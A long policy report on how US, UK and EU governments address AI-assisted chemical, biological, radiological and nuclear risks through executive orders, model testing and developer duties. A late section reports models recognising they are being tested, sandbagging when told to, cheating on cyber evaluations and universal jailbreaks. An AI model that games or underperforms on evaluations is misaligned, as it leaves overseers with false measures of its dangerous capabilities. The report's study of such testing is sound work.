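| Build the capability to test models for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy | 21 February 2025 | Model test |
| Complete the first nuclear and radiological tests | Energy | 22 April 2025 | Model test |
| Test at least two frontier models before release, including for help with chemical or biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 | Model test |
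| Tell developers how to measure chemical and biological weapons capabilities | AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 | Model test |
| Convene universities and publishers on standards for publishing biological and chemical models and data | National Science Foundation | 22 April 2025 | Control on tools and research |
| Plan future classified tests for chemical and biological risks | Energy, DHS, AI Safety Institute | 22 May 2025 | Model test |
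| Support tools to screen DNA orders, computational research and work sent to automated laboratories | Defense, Health, Energy, DHS, National Science Foundation and others | 21 June 2025 | DNA screening; control on research |
| Set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy | 21 July 2025 | Model test |
| Report test results to the president, then again every year | AI Safety Institute; Energy | 21 July 2025 | Model test |
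| Write guidance on computational biology and chemistry | OSTP, National Security Council staff, White House pandemic office | 17 April 2026 | Control on research |

Two other tasks had no fixed date. DHS had to supply threat information and technical advice for the chemical and biological tests. Agencies that built and released their own models trained largely on biological or chemical data had to follow, where feasible, the AI Safety Institute's guidance once it was published.

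The White House required the Department of Energy to finish its initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. The department had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training intended to make it more capable. Testing after further training matters most for open-weight models, which anyone with the skill can retrain. By contrast, the AI Safety Institute's tests were "subject to private sector cooperation", so a company could refuse to take part.

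The plan for classified tests also required officials to find ways to keep the tests from being mistaken for weapons work (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). A government laboratory that checks whether a model can help design a pathogen may look to another country like a laboratory developing one.

Trump took office on 20 January 2025, a month before the first deadline in the table, so Biden could not see any of these tasks through.

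### The revocation of January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his second term through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda in total. In it, he gave no reason specific to AI and did not mention CBRN weapons. He also told his national security adviser to review all Biden-era national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

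Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for this. The order does not name CBRN risks either.

Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, as Trump reported to Congress on 17 March 2025 in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). He had already referred to "the revoked Executive Order 14110" on 23 January. Some papers wrongly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14292, his May 2025 order on the safety of biological research, probably because that order also concerns DNA screening.

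The OECD (2026) makes a different mistake in its database of AI policies, where it credits Executive Order 14179 with revoking Biden's order and "all actions taken under it". The second half is more misleading, because Trump ordered a review of those actions and did not cancel them all.

### What happens to work already done under a revoked order

Revoking an executive order ends the president's instruction to the agencies but does not automatically undo what they have produced. Finished studies remain available, signed contracts remain in force, and guidance stands until someone withdraws or replaces it. An agency normally has to follow a legal procedure to repeal a regulation it has issued under a statute.

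In January 2025, Trump ordered senior White House advisers to identify actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies would suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If they couldn't do so immediately, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. A rule could therefore remain in place for months with little effect.

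The DNA screening framework remained in place after the order was revoked because OSTP had already issued it, but the president's instruction that research funders enforce it was gone. In March 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the new administration to "preserve and reaffirm" the framework, which would have made no sense if the revocation had abolished it.

Unfinished tasks are more at risk of being dropped. An agency can continue them under its own legal powers and budget, but it no longer has a presidential deadline to meet, and its leaders may prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

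NSM-25 remained in place for more than 16 months after the order that had called for it was revoked. Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 together with its "associated guidance", but did not list that guidance. An official with a test method written under NSM-25 would have to work out whether it still applied.

### America's AI Action Plan (July 2025)

The Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon create new risks in cyberattacks and weapons development. It names all four CBRN categories and adds explosives, which Biden's order and the testing passages of his memorandum left out.

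CAISI has the main task, which is to evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers and with help from agencies that have expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks. It must also work with national security agencies and research institutions to keep its tests up to date, while federal agencies are to recruit leading AI researchers for such work. These testing provisions have no deadlines.

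Biden's 2023 order was mostly about people misusing American companies' models. The US government later added that these models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". On this view, testing them is also intelligence work, which may explain why a government hostile to regulation kept the testing.

The biosecurity section has two tasks on DNA. First, the government is to require every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to use DNA suppliers and synthesis tools that have robust screening of sequences and customers. No agency is assigned to lead this task. Second, OSTP is to bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data about possibly fraudulent or malicious customers. If a supplier refuses a suspicious order today, the customer can try another supplier that may not know about the refusal.

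On paper, the Action Plan's funding rule is stronger than Biden's, which applied to life sciences research and accepted a supplier's own statement as proof. The plan extends the rule to all federally funded science and calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". NTI's *Public Comment Response to RFI* had also urged the administration to lead international work on AI safety and DNA screening, since the AI and DNA synthesis industries are spread across many countries. The plan partly meets this request by calling it essential to work with allies to get the screening measures adopted.

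The plan lists these tasks as "Recommended Policy Actions", whereas Biden had written that agencies "shall" act by set dates. Other parts of the plan could increase the need for safeguards. The administration wants to invest in automated laboratories that scientists can use remotely, release more scientific data, and encourage open-weight models. NSM-25 had called for tools to screen work sent to automated laboratories, but the plan's biosecurity section does not.

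### The framework, order and memorandum of 2026

On 20 March 2026, the Trump White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike the Action Plan, it is a set of proposals for Congress to turn into law, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains. On frontier models, the White House asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what these models can do, assess the security implications and plan mitigations with developers. CBRN testing would fit that description, but the passage does not mention CBRN weapons, specify an agency or set a date. The White House also asks Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI.

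Two presidential documents followed in June, beginning with Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as focused mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and as continuing to rely on voluntary evaluations and existing legal powers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) refers to new "cyber and national security considerations". That phrase is broad enough to include CBRN misuse but does not commit anyone to work on it.

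The second was the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25. Its public text contains no CBRN provision. In it, Trump mainly seeks to get the best commercial models to soldiers and intelligence staff quickly, and to stop suppliers from switching them off. He defines "AI security" as protecting AI systems themselves, from design to deployment. The testing methods he orders within 120 days are for checking the government's own systems, not for assessing whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent.

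Two passages could cover CBRN work. Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise foreign AI uses that threaten national security, which could include a foreign weapons programme. He also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Biden's memorandum had a classified annex too, so nobody outside government can fully compare the two.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified replacing NSM-25 on the grounds that it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. Neither complaint is about testing models for weapons risks, so the administration may have dropped the CBRN tasks simply because they were in a document it disliked for other reasons.

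*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the two June directives as a turn towards caution after a period when companies had a relatively free hand. That may be right for cyber risks. For CBRN risks, the public documents show a turn away from caution, because the June memorandum withdrew a long list of tasks with deadlines without replacing them.

### Which tasks survived

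In the table, "dropped" means that Trump withdrew the instruction and did not restore it in the Action Plan's sections on frontier-model risk and biosecurity or in the public text of the June 2026 memorandum. An agency may still be doing the work by choice.

| Task | Under Biden, 2023–2024 | Action Plan, 2025 | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for chemical and biological risks | AI Safety Institute leads, with dates | CAISI leads, no dates | Kept |
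| Test models for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy leads, with dates | CAISI leads, with help from expert agencies | Reworded |
| Test models for help with explosives | None | CAISI leads | Added in 2025 |
| Report test results to the president every year | AI Safety Institute and Energy | None | Dropped in 2026 |
| Make developers report on their models | Commerce | None | Dropped in 2025 |
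| Study how AI could aid CBRN misuse | DHS; Defense, through the National Academies | None | Dropped in 2025 |
| Make federally funded researchers buy from DNA suppliers that screen | Life sciences funders | All federally funded science, with enforcement | Reworded and widened |
| Stress-test DNA screening and report every year | DHS | None | Dropped in 2025 |
| Help DNA suppliers share data on suspicious customers | None | OSTP | Added in 2025 |
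| Review federal data for CBRN risks | All agencies | None | Dropped in 2025 |
| Set standards for publishing biological and chemical models | National Science Foundation | None | Added in 2024, dropped in 2026 |
| Write guidance on computational biology and chemistry | OSTP and others | None | Added in 2024, dropped in 2026 |

Dropping a study has little effect if the agency has already delivered it. Losing the yearly reports and stress tests is more serious, because they would have shown whether the remaining safeguards worked.

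### Whether executive action is enough

A president can act much faster than Congress. Biden's order gave agencies between 90 and 270 days for their first tasks. Testing also suits executive action because it requires skilled staff, secure facilities and willing companies more than new legal powers. Officials can also update their instructions as models change. Biden told Commerce to revise the technical conditions for its reporting rule "as needed on a regular basis", whereas Congress would have to amend a figure written into a statute.

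This approach partly survived the change of government. Model testing and DNA screening both continued under a president who had revoked the original order on his first day in office. Advocates presented them as his own policies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) described its proposals as building on the administration's "decisive leadership". The November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA still relies on a funding condition.

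The new administration kept these CBRN tasks because it wanted them, though nothing obliged it to. It could end the reporting duty on developers with one line in a list of revoked orders. A president can also assign tasks that fall due after he leaves office, as Biden did, but his successor has no duty to finish them.

Executive orders have limited power over private companies, and developers could decline the voluntary tests. Enforcement inside government is also weak. Trump's orders and his 2026 memorandum all include the usual clause that they create no right "enforceable at law or in equity", so a citizen could not use them to sue an agency for missing a deadline. Carrying them out also depends on money that Congress controls.

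A later president could not revoke a statutory duty by executive order. Even the Trump White House turned to Congress in March 2026 when it wanted lasting capacity to assess frontier models, and CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also considers what Congress should do next. But Congress could write a poor test into law, and an agency can neglect a statutory duty almost as easily as one set by a president.

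Congress could require developers to submit their most capable models for CBRN tests and require CAISI to report the results every year, while leaving the agencies to decide what the tests contain.

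## Government studies and tests of AI models

American and British officials already test AI models for dangerous abilities by agreement with the developers, and they share most of the results only with those developers and other officials. If Congress required CBRN tests, it would make an existing practice compulsory. Executive Order 14110 also commissioned two broader studies, one from the Department of Homeland Security and one from the National Academies.

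### The Homeland Security report

The US Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office studied which AI models posed CBRN risks and how to oversee them. It issued its report on 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert. The 24-page report became public on 21 June, MeriTalk reports.

The report seems to rest on consultation and expert judgment, since press accounts of it mention no new experiments or model tests.

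The office concluded that publicly available AI tools could make it easier to learn how to develop and deliver chemical and biological weapons, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Laboratory access was still an obstacle, but the office worried that an attacker might anonymously use a cloud lab, which runs experiments for remote customers, to make part of a weapon. It also expected AI to magnify existing weaknesses in US chemical and biological security rules, which could lead to accidents as well as attacks. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the office's concern about attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks".

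The office also found that developers tested their own models in inconsistent ways and that some lacked access to experts on these weapons. In FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, said that the leading developers had all made safety commitments to the president but "they're not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

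The office recommended criteria for keeping sensitive training data, such as genetic sequences linked to toxicity, out of public databases. It wanted a standard framework for outsiders to test models before release and for developers to report hazards afterwards. It also wanted the government to write test questions with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", though FedScoop found it unclear what that would involve. Testers who passed background checks would get training on CBRN threats. Biological laboratories would consider appointing an official to monitor the point where digital designs become physical material.

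The recommendations were not binding. The department told Nextgov that it would explore ways to carry them out through existing interagency groups, and would add AI to its own threat assessments and purchasing plans. Biden's October 2024 memorandum covered some of the same subjects, but Trump rescinded it. Outside testing before release has made the most progress of the recommendations, and CAISI now does this testing under agreements with individual companies.

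The provision that ordered the study is complete at level 3.

### The National Academies report

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) examined whether AI tools trained on biological data could help someone design a transmissible agent capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic. It considered general chatbots only as possible future assistants for using biological tools. The Department of Defense sponsored the study (Fuller, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, 2025).

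The committee reviewed published research, heard from experts and held three public meetings between August and October 2024. Its members saw no classified information and did not try to judge who might attempt an attack. They used the National Academies' 2018 framework for synthetic biology to consider how much AI added to each stage of biological engineering, from design to building, testing and learning from the results. They found that AI helped most with ideas and design.

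AI tools were less helpful for more complex designs. Existing tools could design toxins, including some that might evade DNA screening, but the committee expected any harm to be local. Tools could predict a few specific features linked to a pathogen's virulence, but scarce data and complicated biology limited their use for modifying pathogens. No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. Anyone with a dangerous design would still have to physically make and test it.

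Because a shortage of data limited the tools, the committee recommended that the government monitor for new data. It asked the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to write an "if-then" strategy. For example, if researchers established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, officials would check whether AI models could now predict or design virulence. Crossing a threshold would trigger a risk assessment and protective measures. This approach avoids restricting research based on guesses about future tools, but it works only if someone defines the thresholds and keeps monitoring for new data.

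The committee also wanted federal agencies to fund and publish more biological datasets suited to AI. Those datasets could speed up work on vaccines and disease surveillance, but they could also provide data that a dangerous tool lacked. The committee therefore recommended keeping careful records of where data came from and weighing risks against benefits.

Four months later, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which includes tasks on model testing and biosecurity but no if-then strategy. The committee had written, as one example, that if a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials should assess the risk of bioweapon development. The working bacteriophages since designed with the Evo models make this example less hypothetical, but they do not prove that a model can generate such viruses predictably. Without an if-then strategy, no official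 is responsible for deciding whether one can.

### How a government tests a model

Testers need the developer's permission to use a model before its release, so the process usually starts with an agreement on what access the testers will get and what information both sides will share. After release, testers can use the public version as any customer would.

Giving the government early access to a model lets a company fix problems before anyone can exploit them. Trump's June 2026 executive order asked companies to provide this access voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers also frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. With its safeguards in place, a model may refuse a question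 about a pathogen, which doesn't show whether it could answer.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two private sets of questions for testing AI models, one for biology and one for chemistry. Each has more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as laboratory techniques and experimental design. People with PhDs or equivalent experience also answered the questions, so the testers could compare the models' scores with theirs.

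Longer tasks come closer to real work. UK AISI asks models to write protocols, or step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures, and a grading system built from AI models scores each one from 1 to 10. A score under 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. Staff have had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. In other tasks, the model works as an agent with web search and biology software and must find the genetic sequences that a design requires.

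Specialists also act as attackers, a practice called red-teaming, and try to make a model with its safeguards on answer requests it should refuse. Human uplift studies then test whether novices can use the information the model provides.

Some of the work is classified, partly because comparing a model's answers with secret weapons data could show an attacker which answers were right. CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified environments.

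Finally, the testers report to the company and to others in government. The company may retrain the model or strengthen its safeguards, and the institute may publish a summary.

### CAISI and its taskforce

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and the testing of models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024 and renegotiated them to fit the AI Action Plan, so all five major American frontier developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

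The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce gives CAISI access to other agencies' weapons expertise, which a standards body could not easily hire itself. The taskforce includes experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. Participants can join evaluations and regularly comment on them.

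CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the May announcement, including some of unreleased models. NIST gives no scores and does not say how many of the tests covered CBRN risks. Tom's Hardware lists biosecurity, chemical weapons and cybersecurity among the centre's main subjects, but CAISI does not appear to have published chemistry or biology figures comparable to Britain's.

The agreements are a means of carrying out the Action Plan's testing task, so the task is rated level 3. It is not rated higher because developers are not required to take part.

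### What UK AISI has measured

UK AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. Its 2025 trends report covers models released up to October 2025, before the Mythos models and Claude Opus 5. The table gives the report's main comparisons between models and experts. Model scores marked "about" are calculated from the percentage by which the institute says models beat the experts.

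| Test | Experts' score | Best models by late 2025 | First model to beat the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | About 61% | Early 2024 |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Improving quickly, with a smaller lead than in biology | No separate date given |
| Troubleshooting questions | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Up to about 83% | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from photographs (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts | Mid-2025 |

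From late 2024, models could also write workable protocols. They were weaker at designing plasmids, rings of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences from high-level instructions but often joined them in the wrong order.

The most direct measure of uplift comes from a study in which non-experts tried to write a protocol for viral recovery, the production of live virus from genetic material. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In a hypothetical case where 20% of the internet-only group succeeded, about 54% of the group with the model would have succeeded at that odds ratio.

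That is a large effect, whereas the randomized trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in who finished the core laboratory tasks. Both results can be right, because the British participants produced a document while the American ones had to do the laboratory work. UK AISI also reports that novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no figures or comparison group for this, and keen participants may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully.

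Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system they tested. Biological safeguards had nonetheless improved. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one leading model to answer biological misuse requests, but more than seven hours with another model released six months later. A novice would probably need far longer. The institute cautions that getting an answer does not prove danger, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

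Protection was much weaker outside biology, which matters for governments whose provisions cover all four CBRN categories. It also varied between companies, mostly according to how much effort each had put in. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition to attack AI systems, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

In October 2026 the institute published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which tests whether developers can make open-weight biological models safer by leaving viral proteins out of the training data. The researchers trained models of different sizes, up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with and without those proteins. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viral proteins but kept their ability with other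 proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

However, anyone who has the model can train it further on the missing data. The UK AI Security Institute calls the method effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable". It also published a test of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to a tool will give less protection than its developer expects.

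### Cyber results and cooperation between institutes

Much of what the institutes publish is about hacking. Between January and late October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published two blog posts labelled as chemistry and biology, both on 26 October, and at least eight about cyber capabilities or cyber defence. Its widely reported findings on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview that year were about simulated cyberattacks, so they are not evidence that either model could help with a pathogen or a nerve agent.

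The imbalance between cyber and biology testing probably has practical causes. A cyber test can run overnight on a simulated network, and a computer can check whether the attack succeeded. A biology test may need a laboratory and weeks of work, and publishing the details could help someone cause harm.

Cooperation between governments also leans toward cybersecurity. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and their institutes evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release later that year. In July 2026 the institutes jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. A 2025 international exercise on testing AI agents covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

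UK AISI signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 to work on testing methods and share findings, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. Both could spread British methods, but neither is evidence that Australia or Germany tests models for CBRN risks. An international network of institutes met in Seoul in July to work on common evaluation practices. Common methods would help most where one country's institute has a laboratory or a question set that another lacks.

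### Where testing falls short

Companies can stop cooperating with CAISI. The center has no permanent legal standing, and bills to give it one have not passed, according to Tom's Hardware. It is also exposed to politics. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was pushed out after four days as its director, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. A Senate bill, S. 3952, would have NIST develop AI standards and evaluation tools and would address the use of AI to develop CBRN threats, according to the Congressional Research Service.

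Voluntary access to models has worked better than one might expect. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while it was in court with the Pentagon over being labelled a supply chain risk. Companies also hand over unreleased models with the safeguards removed, whereas a company that resented a legal duty to give access might provide only the minimum. But the developers most willing to cooperate may not be the ones whose models most need testing.

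Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that the institute had until then shared results mainly with companies and within government. The United States is more secretive. By the beginning of August 2026, the White House had finalised a framework for testing frontier models under the June order, but it still had not published it in September. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release it. According to CBS News, neither the government nor companies have to release results or disclose that a test took place. OpenAI chose to announce that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra for testing.

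UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks on the grounds that they could aid misuse. That is a good reason to keep questions and model answers secret, but a poor reason to hide whether a company took part. Britain has shown that a middle course is possible by publishing scores without the models' names. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith".

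Question sets also become less useful to officials once every frontier model beats the experts on troubleshooting, because another high score does little to show whether the new model is more dangerous than the last. UK AISI has responded with harder tests that use photographs and long protocols, and with human studies. It also plans to test whether models can generate hypotheses and predict experimental results. These tests take longer and cost more, and some rely on AI graders whose reliability the institute is still working to establish.

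Its staff also accept that they may underestimate what models can do. In 2026 they showed that agents scored higher when testers gave them more computing power. A test run with little computing power might therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

A model that recognises a test could behave differently during it. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an agent that, despite countermeasures, worked out the name of the organisation testing it and inferred the identity of a human operator. Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute had seen models do this when told to, but by the end of 2025 it had no evidence that they did it spontaneously. It has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Cheating would normally raise a model's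 score, whereas sandbagging could make a model with dangerous biological knowledge look harmless.

Governments have tested biological design tools much less than general-purpose language models. UK AISI mainly evaluates general-purpose language models, and the Action Plan assigns frontier models to CAISI. The National Academies committee studied biological tools but excluded chatbots. Combinations of the two can therefore escape attention, such as a chatbot that picks a design tool, runs it and interprets the output for a novice. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, by Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, begins to examine such combinations, and UK AISI's October work has begun to address the tools themselves. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), also treats the evaluation of biological AI systems as a separate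 subject.

The most serious gap is that nobody has said publicly what must happen after a bad test result. CAISI's agreements are meant to produce "voluntary product improvements". UK AISI compares models with the developers' own risk thresholds. The Homeland Security office and the National Academies committee recommended government thresholds of some kind. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis, in addition to voluntary safeguards.

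The UK AI Security Institute argues that testing is useful even without such a rule. Strong safeguards on the most capable models delay dangerous abilities becoming cheap and widely available, which gives governments time to prepare. In late 2025, the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. A government that learned of a dangerous ability in a closed model might have about that long before people could download something similar. That is little time to write a regulation, but enough to carry out one that officials had already prepared.

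## Duties on AI developers

Some governments already have rules for frontier developers, so they would not have to start drafting them after a bad test result. These range from joint declarations that urge developers to take care, the weakest, to statutes backed by fines, the strongest. Most of the statutes stem more from legislatures than from national AI strategies.

### Joint declarations and company promises

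In November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the EU agreed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) expresses particular concern about "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology" but does not mention weapons. It states that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about how they will measure and limit harmful capabilities. No developer signed the declaration, so companies made no commitment under it.

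In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They left out radiological and nuclear weapons, and the possibility that a model could help a government's weapons programme. China was not among the countries listed.

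The ministers also planned to identify the point at which a model's risk would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the Paris summit produced no common approach to the safety of advanced AI. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's final declaration.

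Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made their own commitments in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a framework for measuring its models' risks and state which risks it considered intolerable. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below their thresholds. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the same document.

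That promise goes further than anything in the ministers' statement, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) took the ministers' plan as a sign that governments were ready to challenge limits that companies set for themselves. After the Paris summit, companies still had no common threshold to meet. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of the time without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

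### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under it, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The passage does not mention radiological or nuclear weapons, although the phrase "areas like" means companies could include them.

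Monitoring is the first of four layers of control. Each company will also have an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them independently, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government will not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. One auditor might therefore ask for a long human study of biological uplift, while another accepts a set of multiple-choice questions.

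The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". When the signatories met officials on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). The controls were reportedly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. It is unclear how much of the auditors' time will go to biology and chemistry.

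The accord is at level 3 on the implementation scale, like CAISI's testing agreements, because companies can withdraw from it. The Congressional Research Service explains that Trump's June 2026 order on testing models before release also does not license developers or require clearance.

### The US reporting duty and its compute thresholds

President Biden's 2023 reporting duty was legally binding. Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about their test results, their training plans and their measures to protect the model files from theft.

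Executive Order 14110 set two interim compute thresholds so that Commerce could quickly tell which models the duty covered. The thresholds were 10²⁶ operations for any model and 10²³ for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data. The order used compute because a developer can estimate it before a training run starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because biological models are much smaller than the models behind chatbots.

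A common estimate of training computation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces of data that a model processes during training. For each token, the computer does roughly six operations per parameter, about two to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion tokens, each of which is one letter of DNA. The estimate is:

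6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 22 times the biological threshold but about 1/45 of the general one. The table applies the same formula to two smaller Evo models and an invented chatbot.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo (2024) | 7 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²² | About an eighth of 10²³ |
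| Evo 2, small version | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | Almost exactly 10²³ |
| Evo 2, large version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 times 10²³ |
| Invented chatbot | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Just over 10²⁶ |

Under the general threshold alone, Commerce would have learned about the chatbot but none of the DNA models. The biological threshold also covers the large Evo 2, but not the first Evo. The small Evo 2 is so close to this threshold that rounding determines whether it is covered. With slightly fewer than 7 billion parameters, it would fall below the threshold, although a scientist using it would notice no difference.

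A regulator also cannot tell from the amount of computation what the training data contained. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. If they had included those genomes and trained for just as long, the estimate of computation would have been the same, but the model might have been more dangerous. A developer could also add the missing data later. Further training of the large Evo 2 model on 10 billion letters of viral DNA would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, around a fortieth of the biological threshold, so a regulator who counted only the new training would miss it.

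The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" also raised doubts. According to the think tank CNAS (2023), such a model had to be trained on broad data and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". The large version of Evo 2 has enough parameters, but a lawyer could argue that DNA alone is not broad data. The duty also applied to companies, and the Arc Institute is a nonprofit. Commerce would have had to settle these questions before it could rely on the biological threshold.

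The US Department of Commerce began requiring reports from AI developers in early 2024 and in September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement before the rule was final. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 a month later, so the reporting duty never applied to it. The duty had reached level 4 before the revocation, and no federal rule has replaced it.

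### The European Union

The EU has the most detailed law. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless its developer can show otherwise. This threshold is a tenth of the US figure for general models. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that systemic risks include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons. The Act's introductory recitals name all four CBRN categories.

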